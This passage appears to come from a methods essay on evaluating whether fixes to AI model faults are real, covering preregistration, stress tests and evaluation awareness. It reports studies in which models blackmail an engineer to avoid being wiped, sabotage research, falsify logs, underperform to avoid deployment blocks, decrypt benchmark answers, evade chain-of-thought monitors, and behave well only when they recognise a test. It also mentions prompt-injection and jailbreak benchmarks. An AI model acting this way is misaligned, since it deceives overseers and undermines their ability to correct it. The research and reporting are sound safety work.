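Preregistration guards against this because researchers write down their predictions, measurements and success criteria before they collect the data. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), a replication study, filed its plan in a public registry before any of the runs that would test it. The plan sets a criterion for each of five hypotheses. One hypothesis predicts a negligible effect, which the plan defines as a correlation below 0.10 in absolute value. The plan also specifies which tests the correction for multiple comparisons covers, so nobody could choose a more convenient set later.

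Even experts can predict results poorly. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026), a study of methods that try to improve a model's results for the worst-served group, recorded 18 predictions after its researchers had worked extensively with the same measurements. Five held, nine failed and four held in part. If the paper had reported only the final results, readers could not have told which findings the researchers had expected and which they had explained afterwards. In *Not One Belief* (2026), both registered hypotheses failed in a pilot study. The paper reports these failures and labels everything else exploratory, except for two later registered studies.

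A private record of predictions is weaker than a public one. Gupta, Zhang and Jin kept a running file of predictions in their study of misleading hints, and they acknowledge that they cannot certify its timestamps externally. They also wrote later batches of predictions after seeing the results of earlier ones, which is legitimate because they tell the reader the order.

Holm's correction is a common choice for the tests themselves. It sorts the p-values of m tests from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, stopping at the first that fails. If the developer checks five kinds of bias, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.01, which in McNemar's test requires eight changes, all in one direction, instead of six. Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons in their audit of demographic bias, which would require eleven. Benjamini and Hochberg's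 method, which Pope and colleagues used, is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, while Holm's limits the chance of even one, so it suits a search for side effects that someone will follow up.

Corrections for multiple comparisons protect against false claims of a difference, but they don't support a claim that no difference exists, because they make it easier to miss real differences. A developer who wants to say that no group suffers from name bias should run an equivalence test for each group and make the claim only if every test succeeds.

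### What a larger sample cannot settle

Suppose the developer does all this, tests 3,000 fresh pairs and finds no biased decision. If fine-tuning had changed nothing relevant and the bias rate were still 1.5 per cent, the probability of this result would be far below one in a billion, so the developer can reject that explanation.

The clean results barely help distinguish removal from narrow suppression. Suppose that under narrow suppression the old mechanism still biases the decision on one in 10,000 pairs like those in the benchmark. The probability that all 3,000 pairs come out clean is then 0.74, compared with 1 under removal. The likelihood ratio is 1.35, which raises the probability of removal from the earlier 25 per cent to 31. If the suppression works on every pair like these, the ratio is exactly 1, even with three million pairs. Statistics can establish that the drop in biased decisions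 is real, but not whether removal or narrow suppression produced it.

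## Does the improvement hold in situations unlike the benchmark?

A stress test can help the résumé developer where 3,000 more pairs could not, if it tests the model in a situation that a narrow fix does not cover. The choice of situation matters a lot, because a model can pass one stress test and fail another.

### Why models with equal scores differ elsewhere

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. Held-out data come from the same source as the training data but play no part in training. Because the procedure selects only for held-out performance, arbitrary details such as the random seed determine which of these models the developer gets.

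The paper's simplest example is an epidemic forecast. Infections at first grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Forecasters can therefore estimate this difference from early case counts, but not β or D separately. If infections grow at a rate of 0.2 per day, both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 fit the data. In the standard epidemic model, the first pair implies that 30 per cent of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second implies less than 5 per cent. More case counts from the same early weeks would not help forecasters choose between the two pairs.

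D'Amour and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in BERT. They trained five copies from different seeds and fine-tuned each one 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models were between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent accurate on ordinary test sentences. Like Sellam and colleagues, they also tested how closely the models' gender associations for occupations matched real employment statistics. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, a range at least as wide as earlier research had found between entirely different types of model. A model's accuracy on ordinary sentences barely predicted how much it relied on stereotypes (the rank correlation was 0.08).

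A stress test can also be harder for every model. In another experiment, the team trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. Average accuracy fell from 75.9 per cent on ordinary photographs to 19.7 per cent on heavily pixelated ones, which shows that pixelated photographs are difficult. The standard deviation of accuracy across classifiers rose from about 0.1 to 2.4 percentage points. D'Amour and colleagues take this wider spread, rather than the drop in accuracy, as evidence of underspecification, because classifiers trained in the same way had come to rely on different features.

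The résumé developer could therefore fine-tune twice and find no biased decisions in 200 pairs either time, even though one run removed the mechanism and the other only suppressed it narrowly. A stress test of one model gives little evidence about the other.

### Choosing the new situation

Situations can differ from the benchmark in many ways, and each kind of narrow suppression would fail in different ones. If the fix depends on the short application form, bias should return in long documents. If the model learned only to disregard names, bias should return when another detail, such as membership of a Black students' association, indicates the applicant's group. If the fix covers only yes-or-no verdicts, bias should return when the model ranks applicants. If the intervention removed the model's whole response to an applicant's group, the model should treat applicants fairly in every case.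 A test with new job titles would be easier to run, but few plausible narrow fixes depend on job titles, so finding no bias would barely change the odds that the fix is narrow.

Many evaluations change the situation only slightly. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, a forum post, compares them to testing a fork-recognising network on a new fork of familiar design, seen from familiar angles. A more serious test would show the network a wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table.

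*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) tests whether fixes devised by AI agents still work under three kinds of change: new scenarios, a new dataset or subject, and a new task format. For social bias, the agents developed their fixes on tasks such as writing reference letters and professional biographies. The held-out test was a story with two characters and new occupations.

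The original model must also show the fault in the new situation. If it already treats names equally in long documents, equal treatment by the debiased model doesn't show an improvement there. Chen and colleagues used a benchmark only if the untrained model scored between 0.05 and 0.9, where 1 is perfect. A model scoring above that range has little room to improve, and one scoring below it may be unable to do the task.

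The developer should preregister the test and what each explanation predicts. Otherwise, they could try ten new situations and report only the cleanest result. A hidden test also loses some of its value once someone uses it to choose between fixes. Chen and colleagues used their held-out benchmark to pick methods for further testing, so they treated it as part of the selection. Their final test was a separate audit with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and converses with the model under test, and a judge scores the worst behaviour in the conversation.

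The developer also needs a control task to check that the debiased model still prefers qualified applicants in the new format, because a model that rejects every applicant treats all names equally. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise a single test of refusing harmful requests, methods that failed a separate check for excessive refusal scored much better on the main test than methods that passed. On one benchmark, they closed 95.2 per cent of the headroom, compared with 43.1 per cent. The worst trained model answered only 6 per cent of harmless requests.

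A control can be too weak. Chen and colleagues rejected a fix if the trained model's confidence interval on any of three ability tests lay entirely below the original model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a fall of up to about 11 to 13 points could pass. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten of the fixes they reported, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. They acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that ability is unchanged, which would take an equivalence test.

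### Training Claude not to blackmail

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several fixes for agentic misalignment in Anthropic's Claude models, both on the test that had revealed the fault and on broader audits. Agentic misalignment occurs when a model working as an agent, with tools and some independence, takes a harmful action to protect itself or its goals. In one fictional scenario, Claude reads a company's e-mails and learns that a man named Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Claude sometimes threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle cancelled the wipe. The main score was the average rate of misbehaviour on three such tempting scenarios, or honeypots, involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

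The team concluded that safety training had mostly failed to cover this behaviour, rather than accidentally encouraging it. Nearly all the safety data for Claude 4 were chat conversations without tools, which had worked for models used mainly for chat but not for agents. The good behaviour also depended on the name in the prompt. In the sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the prompt didn't call the AI Claude but gave it another name.

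The researchers first fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on dilemmas much like the test. They used Claude to generate tens of thousands of these dilemmas, and trained on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent.

The researchers then generated new answers with an added instruction, for example to weigh ethical obligations and act openly, and deleted the instruction before training. The assistant behaved well in both sets of transcripts, but in the new set it more often explained its decision by citing ethics and values. Training on the best of these sets cut the rate to about 3 per cent, and to about 1 per cent when the researchers increased the data from 29 million to 85 million tokens. They concluded that the assistant's reasons mattered more than its actions. The assistant gave these reasons in its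 answers to the user, because the researchers had turned off the model's private reasoning.

In another dataset, the user rather than Claude faced the dilemma. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and Claude gave advice, with no tools and nothing at stake. Three million tokens of this advice produced the same improvement on the honeypots as 85 million tokens of Claude's own dilemmas. The improvement depended on the quality of the answers. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent.

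The researchers also trained models on artificial documents before any chat training. Some documents discussed the constitution in the style of blog posts, academic papers or podcast transcripts. Others were stories about AI systems behaving well, but were not specifically about blackmail. Training on a large collection of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In one comparison, adding about 12,000 stories, many about ordinary difficult conversations, lowered misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

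The advice model and the model trained on the most dilemmas tied on the honeypots, but the advice model had the best overall score of the models compared on Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, a broader audit for misbehaviour. Training on the dilemmas did not generally reduce misbehaviour on held-out audits. In a separate experiment on a smaller Claude model, training on constitution documents and then on good chat answers improved every measure in a lightweight version of the audit. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks.

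Anthropic's released models fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on the dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations very unlike that training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received the newer training. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

### How training near the test hides a fault

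Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on situations like the honeypots makes misalignment harder to detect without much reducing it overall. The honeypots were useful because a model's behavior in them was evidence of how it would behave in a much wider range of situations, most of which nobody could list. A model that resorted to blackmail in a honeypot would probably misbehave elsewhere too. After training on similar dilemmas, a model can behave well in the honeypots and still misbehave in other situations.

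Suppose a broadly misaligned model passes the honeypot test with probability 0.30 and a well-aligned one with probability 0.98 (the numbers here are invented). A pass then has a likelihood ratio of about 3.3 in favour of good alignment. If training on similar dilemmas raises the misaligned model's probability to 0.97, the ratio falls to 1.01. The model may be no better in other situations, and the developer can no longer use this test to find out. Kutasov and colleagues make an exception for narrow problems, such as vulnerability to one particular jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards). For these problems, the behaviour on the test is nearly all that needs fixing.

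Chen and colleagues found that an improvement on one benchmark can carry over little, if at all, to others. Their automated alignment researchers, agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8, tried to make a small model resist prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material it processes). When the agents optimised one benchmark, their best method closed 70.9 per cent of the headroom on it. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed −11.9 per cent, meaning the score got worse, and 2.0 per cent. In experiments with three jailbreak benchmarks, each team of agents improved the score on its own benchmark, but the average change on the others was within 0.03 of zero.

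In the main experiments, the agents worked on three to five benchmarks at once and maximised the geometric mean of the headroom closed, which counts as zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The single-benchmark fix above would therefore score zero, although its ordinary average is about 20 per cent. For all ten alignment failures in the study, the top method beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark. The methods selected for further testing also did better in almost all the Petri audits, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

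Higher benchmark scores did not always come with better audit results. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5 on the audit's ten-point scale, where lower is safer. The top-ranked method in the agents' ranking scored 5.7, one near the middle scored 5.4, and one near the bottom scored 8.1, worse than the untrained model. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two failures, too few to show whether the benefit levels off.

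### Broader training and its controls

Teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour may work because examples alone don't specify which lesson to learn. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Midtraining is a stage between a model's initial training on general text and its fine-tuning. The researchers midtrained two copies of a model on documents that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences. The first copy's documents attributed them to a liking for affordable things, and the second's to a liking for American things. Both copies were then fine-tuned on identical conversations that expressed those preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the first copy favoured affordable art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions, a difference that a test about cheese could not have shown.

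Li and colleagues applied the method to agentic misalignment, using documents about why a model should accept being replaced. Midtraining followed by fine-tuning on simple conversations reduced misbehaviour from 68 to 5 per cent in one model and from 54 to 7 per cent in another. Fine-tuning on conversations with written-out reasoning, but without midtraining, reduced the rates only to 48 and 14 per cent. But when they used much more fine-tuning data on the second model, the rate approached zero with or without midtraining. The stress test had become saturated, and they call for harder ones.

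OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports that the effects mostly did not extend beyond questions close to the training documents. The researchers midtrained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems choosing good actions, and another on the same number about AI systems choosing bad ones. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then learned to reason about mathematics and code, without safety training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copy trained on good actions scored best and the copy trained on bad actions scored worst, as expected. On most chat tests, the two midtrained copies scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third. On agent tests, all three had similar average scores.

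Without the copy trained on bad examples as a control, the chat results would have looked like a modest success for the good documents. But the bad documents helped about as much, so the benefit may have come from any extended discussion of AI alignment, or from greater evaluation awareness, which OpenAI did not control for. Kutasov and colleagues compared their first set of stories with a baseline that skipped them, so that comparison cannot rule out the same possibility. The negative result does not contradict Li and colleagues, who found that midtraining worked far better combined with alignment fine-tuning than alone.

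A second OpenAI study, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues), obtained much broader improvements. It replaced 5 per cent of a model's usual training data with difficult conversations in which the reward depended on traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 evaluations that other researchers or teams had built independently. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for multiple comparisons, 30 improvements and 3 declines were significant.

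These evaluations might still have resembled the training conversations, so the researchers trained another model whose special 5 per cent of conversations concerned only health. It improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. When given impossible programming tasks, for example, it avoided cheating 40.0 per cent of the time, compared with 13.6 per cent for the ordinary model. The researchers also tried keeping the original conversations but rewarding general helpfulness. This produced no significant improvement on any of ten evaluations, while the trait rewards improved seven, so the conversations alone cannot explain the gains.

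The model trained for good traits also refused more often than the ordinary model on the alignment tests, in 23.9 per cent of answers compared with 13.2 per cent. It still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only questions that both models answered. When a prompt told the models to act as bad medical advisers, its average score on health tests fell less, from 0.455 to 0.336, while the ordinary model's fell from 0.395 to 0.144. Both improved about equally when a prompt asked for careful medical advice, so the training had not simply made the model ignore such instructions.

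### Faults that return in their original context

These tests all moved models into unfamiliar situations, but it can be more revealing to test a model in situations closer to the one where it learned the fault. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. The study tested three ways to prevent or repair this. The first was to mix harmless examples into the harmful data, and the second was to fine-tune the model afterwards on helpful, honest and harmless answers. The third, inoculation prompting, was to instruct the model during training to misbehave, so that it would be less likely to misbehave without the instruction.

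With each method, the model could appear well behaved on standard evaluations but misbehave when the prompt resembled the original training data or, after inoculation, the instruction used in training. In these contexts it showed the same broad misalignment as unrepaired models. This is strong evidence of suppression, because a prompt brought the fault back without any new training. Qureshi's summary of an interview with Owain Evans, who worked on these experiments, describes a model trained on a mixture of harmful seafood recipes and normal recipes. It usually behaved normally but became misaligned on particular prompts.

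The résumé developer usually won't know where the model learned its bias. If the bias came from records of past hiring decisions, the stress test should include applications written and laid out like those records. A test that used an entirely new format could miss the bias, even if it looked less like the benchmark.

### Interpreting failures and passes

Suppose the developer tests the debiased model on applications inside long documents, and it treats the two applicants differently in 6 per cent of pairs. The fix may be too narrow to cover long documents, or the model may be making some decisions almost at random because long documents are harder to process. The developer can check by including pairs in which both applications have the same name. If the model also decides differently in 6 per cent of those pairs, randomness could account for all the differences between applicants with different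 names. If it does so in only 0.5 per cent of them and usually favours the same group when the names differ, the bias has probably returned.

Researchers should also run the test on the original model. If it made biased decisions on 6 per cent of these pairs too, the debiasing had no visible effect in long documents. If it made them on 20 per cent, the debiasing carried over in part. The remaining bias could then come from a weakened mechanism or from one that is blocked only some of the time. A failure shows that the fix is incomplete in the new situation, but it doesn't show which part of the mechanism survived.

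Passing a test is evidence against the particular narrow fixes that should have failed it, but the developer should be cautious about assuming that the improvement holds in other situations. D'Amour and colleagues found that results on different stress tests of the same language models were mostly weakly correlated. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared alignment evaluations across a range of OpenAI models and found an average rank correlation of 0.107. Their results suggest that some shared tendency affects the scores, but a good score on one test is poor evidence of a good score on another.

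Several mechanisms could explain even success on many different tests. Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that their training may have entrenched a beneficial persona, a general character that shapes the model's behaviour across subjects. Such a persona could outweigh an old tendency to cheat on programming tasks without removing the computation behind it. A model without that computation could achieve the same 44 improvements.

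## Does the model behave well only because it recognises a test?

A stress test can differ from the benchmark in every other way and still be recognisable as a test. If the résumé model treats applicants equally only when it recognises a test, it will pass stress tests that use short forms, long documents or rankings, but still treat real applicants unequally. The developer needs to know how often the model recognises a test and how doing so changes its decisions.

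### How recognition can produce a perfect score

Suppose a model recognises a share a of the test cases as tests. It fails at a rate r₁ when it recognises a test and r₀ when it doesn't. The benchmark measures a mixture of the two:

failure rate = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₀

If the model seldom thinks about tests in real use, its failure rate there is close to r₀. Suppose the original résumé model recognised half of the 200 pairs and made no biased decisions on them, but made biased decisions on 3 per cent of the rest. That gives the observed rate of 1.5 per cent. If fine-tuning raised the recognised share to 95 per cent and changed nothing else, the expected rate would fall to 0.15 per cent, and the benchmark would find no biased decisions 74 per cent of the time. The rate in real use would still be about 3 per cent. (These numbers are invented.)

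Fine-tuning can teach a model to behave well only when it recognises a test, because it rewards good behaviour whatever the reason for it. Developers' training cases also tend to resemble their test cases. Anthropic found that the honeypots it used to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 were very similar to some in the model's training. Over the later stages of training, the rate at which the model remarked on being tested in these honeypots rose from 20 to 80 per cent.

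Recognition can also increase without any alignment training. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) examined a period of reinforcement learning that made the o3 model more capable, before any safety training and without any alignment tests. On alignment tests, the share of runs containing a statement that the model's alignment was being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent over this period. The share stayed at zero on capability tests, so the model had not simply begun to identify every test as an alignment test.

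The same study tracks what OpenAI calls metagaming, a broader habit of reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight outside the scenario's story. A model can metagame without reasoning about whether it is in a test, for example by obeying an instruction only because a monitor might notice a violation. Such a model would behave well in real use where it expected monitoring, but might not elsewhere. Metagaming increased on both alignment and capability tests. In one test it rose steadily while the length of the model's reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase.

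### Stated and unstated recognition

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers measure stated recognition by having another language model read this reasoning and flag remarks about tests. The results depend heavily on the tests and the measure. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found so much stated recognition in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Yet Anthropic's own measure of stated recognition had improved since Opus 4.5.

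Some remarks about being graded are hard to spot. During training, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" to refer to its grader, and OpenAI found this only through extensive manual review. A model may also recognise a test and write nothing about it. In one of OpenAI's scenarios, o3 has recorded values above a required threshold and is under pressure to falsify the log. Between the end of capability training and release, which included alignment training, metagaming in this scenario fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent of runs and misconduct fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. OpenAI cannot yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or learned not to write down its thoughts about oversight.

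Researchers have to examine a model's activations to find recognition of a test that the model doesn't state. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this in its audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviewed each transcript, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings connected recognition of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 for Mythos 5.1 and 32 for Opus 5.

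cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how recognition changed the model's behaviour, in direction or size. The objection is a good one. The 43 per cent counts transcripts in which recognition appeared to shape some choice, but a developer also needs to know whether the choice got better or worse. The judge is interpreting readings, too, and nobody observed what the model would have done without the recognition.

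An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Anthropic used one on Opus 4.6 in a blackmail scenario and found very high rates of unstated recognition that the scenario was a test. But if the activations represent a fictional company and an opportunity for blackmail, the oracle could infer from them that the scenario is a test, even if Opus 4.6 never did.

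### Changing the signs of a test

The most direct experiment is to give a model the same task with and without a sign that it is a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reported such an experiment on two of Anthropic's models. The task was a honeypot that tempted the model to take a forbidden shortcut. In one condition, the prompt began with the line: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

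| Share of runs with a shortcut | Without the line | With the line | Effect of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | −4 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | −27 points |
| Difference between the models | −23 points | −46 points | |

A developer who tested both models only with the line would have measured a 46-point improvement, twice the 23 points measured without it. Even some of those 23 points might be due to recognition, because Fable 5.2 could have noticed that the honeypot was artificial without being told.

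Other results in the post fit this suspicion. On a broader set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs on average, compared with about 30 per cent for Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. But it cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable grading. In some honeypot runs, it also described its solution using slightly different numbers from those in its code, which hid a material difference in what the code did. peralice tentatively concludes that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5.

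The evidence is limited. The experiment took a couple of days and, because runs are expensive, used only one added line and one honeypot, which peralice picked because the models cheat on it. peralice calls the findings very tentative and dropped the post's original title, which described Fable 5.2 as "Very, Very Paranoid", after a reader's comment raised doubts about that description. From the added line, a model could learn both that it is being tested and that the test measures behaviour, and either could have reduced the cheating. Separating the two effects would take at least two more versions of the line, one that mentions a benchmark without its purpose and one that gives a different purpose, such as measuring programming speed.

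When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5, it labelled some tasks with a false evaluation type or a false desired behaviour. GPT-5 refused more often when the label was for a test of dangerous cyber capabilities or gave refusal as the desired behaviour, and it rarely mentioned the label in its final output.

Researchers can also remove signs of a test instead of adding them. Xiong and colleagues (2025) used a probe to score how much each prompt looked like a test, then rewrote the prompts to look more like ordinary requests while keeping their intent. On the rewritten prompts, several leading models of the time gave about 25 per cent fewer deceptive answers and about 13 per cent more honest ones. If the rewriting worked as intended, signs of a test had been making these models less honest. But the new prompts were also shorter and less structured, and that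 alone could have affected the answers.

### Comparing tests with real use

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, a study from OpenAI, found that all six models they examined did worse in evaluations than in production, which means real use by customers or staff. The study looked at long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and must decide how to respond. It compared each model's success rate in evaluations with its success rate on production decisions that tested a comparable distinction. If recognising a test improved conduct, the models should have done better in the evaluations.

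The gap was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the evaluation was testing. That pattern is only suggestive because it comes from six models, and the evaluations could have been harder than the production decisions. An experiment gives better evidence because it kept the tasks the same and changed what the agent knew about them. Telling the agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Its success rate changed substantially when it was told an objective, rising if the objective was correct and falling if it was incorrect.

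The contrast between these results suggests that a model's beliefs about a test's purpose matter more than its knowledge that it is being tested, though the first result doesn't prove that a bare announcement has no effect, which would require an equivalence test. The résumé developer could therefore present the same pairs in three ways: with no explanation, as a test of racial fairness, and as a test of picking the strongest candidate. If the model makes biased decisions only in the third version, its clean score depends on guessing that the benchmark is about fairness.

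Researchers can avoid tests by measuring real use, but then they can't choose the cases. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, had a language model judge 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In a public collection, 1.9 per cent of sessions contained severe evasion of monitoring or review, and 1.8 per cent contained severely exaggerated claims of success. In sessions from Transluce, the research lab that ran the study, the rates were 0.0 and 0.1 per cent. Zhang warns against comparing models on these data because each model worked on a different, non-random subset. Similarly, the résumé developer couldn't fairly compare the old and new models if the old one had screened engineers and the new one had screened sales staff.

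Deployment simulation tests every model on the same realistic cases. OpenAI takes the beginnings of real conversations and lets the model under test continue them, and it reports that this context seems to reduce evaluation awareness significantly. To check the method, OpenAI registered predictions of how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would show each of 20 undesirable behaviours after release. The simulation covers only risks common enough to appear in current traffic, so it could miss a bias that affects one rare kind of applicant. The résumé developer could replay last year's real applications through both versions of the model, with the names swapped in half of them.

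### Weakening the representation of a test

Researchers can also leave the input alone and weaken the model's internal representation of a test. They look for a direction v in the activations that separates test-like inputs from ordinary ones, then subtract some amount α of it while the model runs:

h′ = h − αv

Here h is the original activation and h′ the altered one. If misconduct increases, recognition may have been holding it down.

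Anthropic reported this experiment in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks). Weakening a direction labelled "Testing vs. Conversation" moderately increased misaligned behaviour in automated audits, and the model said less often that it recognised a test. The altered model misbehaved more often than unaltered Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, though less often than unaltered Sonnet 4.5. Recognition therefore affected behaviour enough to change the models' ranking. But this doesn't show that Opus 4.6 is worse than Opus 4.5, which might also have misbehaved more if altered in the same way.

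Any change to a model's activations can make it less capable or more erratic, and that alone might increase misconduct. Anthropic therefore repeated the experiment with random directions, which had much smaller effects. The other directions it had found for evaluation awareness also had much smaller effects. A stricter control would use random directions that harm the model's general abilities as much as the test direction does.

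The estimate could still be too low, because weakening the direction may mainly stop a model from mentioning the test rather than recognising it. In the blackmail scenario, the activation oracle still detected fairly high rates of unstated recognition after Anthropic had weakened the direction. The estimate could instead be too high if the direction also represents something else, such as general caution, because weakening that would itself cause misconduct.

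### When recognition makes conduct worse

Recognising the test seems to have improved behaviour in Anthropic's experiment, but in OpenAI's study of metagaming it accompanied both good and bad behaviour. In one scenario, the model is told to fill in a private survey and then give a copy to a safety board, which will deny it upgrades if the answers seem too power-seeking. During capability training, o3 reasoned more and more about oversight in this scenario, but it falsified the copy about as often at the end as at the start.

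In another scenario, the prompt states that a score above a threshold will block the model's deployment, which gives the model a reason to answer badly on purpose. Between the end of capability training and release, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent of runs and misconduct from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent. When OpenAI ran a version in which a score below the threshold would block deployment, the model's reasoning about the evaluation did not increase significantly during capability training, so the stated consequence of a score affected how much the model reasoned about the test.

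A model that recognises a test can also use that knowledge to cheat. BrowseComp is a benchmark that asks models to find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. A model answering similar questions for an ordinary user would have no encrypted answers to find.

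Most of these results make sense if recognising a test affects a model's behaviour through its guess about what will score well. OpenAI gives the example of a model that correctly identifies an alignment test but wrongly concludes that it should obey every instruction, when the test is scored on refusing dangerous ones. The same model could behave better than usual in a test whose purpose it guesses correctly. Developers therefore have to measure whether recognition makes the model behave better or worse in each test, rather than assume that it always makes the model look better.

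### Measuring awareness before and after an intervention

GPT-6.2 Astra illustrates why test recognition matters when scores stay flat. It performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but showed more signs of evaluation awareness, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time and takes the similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground.

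That conclusion follows if recognising a test improves the model's behaviour. If recognition worsens behaviour, the same scores could hide an improvement. Suppose an older model recognises 20 per cent of tests, and fails 10 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest, for an overall failure rate of 6 per cent. A newer model recognises 60 per cent, still fails 10 per cent of those and never fails the rest. Its overall rate is also 6 per cent, but its failure rate in real use could have fallen from about 5 per cent to nearly zero. To tell which interpretation is right, OpenAI would need to measure the recognition rate (a) and the failure rates with and without recognition (r₁ and r₀) in both models.

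Counting how often each model says it is being tested is, on its own, a poor way to compare their awareness of tests. The system card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitors in some tests. If the newer model writes down less of what it recognises, the count will understate the increase in awareness.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists evaluation awareness and external validity (whether results hold outside the test) among the issues with static evaluations, its term for fixed tests of known risks. OpenAI supplements these evaluations with deployment simulation, audits that search for failures, and monitoring during training and internal use. It has also begun to track the gap that Hsu and Arnesen measured.

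The résumé developer should run every check on both the original and the fine-tuned model, giving each the same pairs with and without signs of a test, and with a control line unrelated to testing. If the developer also weakens the internal representation of a test, they should find the direction that represents it separately in each model, because fine-tuning may have moved it. If removing the signs of a test brings bias back in the fine-tuned model but makes no difference in the original, the intervention has probably taught the model to recognise the audit.

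The original model made only three biased decisions, so these comparisons should again use log-odds instead of counts. Suppose the applicant's name shifts the log-odds by 0.10 more when the signs of a test are removed, and the shifts with and without those signs vary independently between pairs, each with a standard deviation of 0.6. By Kotawala's formula, the developer needs about 565 pairs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change in one model. Showing that the change is larger in the fine-tuned model than in the original requires more pairs.

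## What do matched changes to the input show?

The résumé developer's pairs of applications, identical except for the name, are counterfactual pairs. So far they have mainly been used to catch biased decisions. Counterfactual pairs can also measure how strongly a feature affects the output, whether the feature is irrelevant, like a name, or relevant, like a qualification.

### The effect of a feature

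The effect of a feature is the average difference in output across counterfactual pairs:

effect = (1/N) × Σ [s(xᵢ, A) − s(xᵢ, B)]

Here xᵢ is one of N applications, A and B are two versions of the feature, and s is the model's score. In the résumé example, A and B are names and s is the log-odds of an invitation. Four invented applications show the calculation:

| Application | Name common among white Americans | Name common among Black Americans | Difference |
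|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.10 | 1.70 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.30 |
| 4 | −1.50 | −1.50 | 0.00 |

The effect is 0.30, although the name changes only the third decision if the model invites everyone whose log-odds are above zero.

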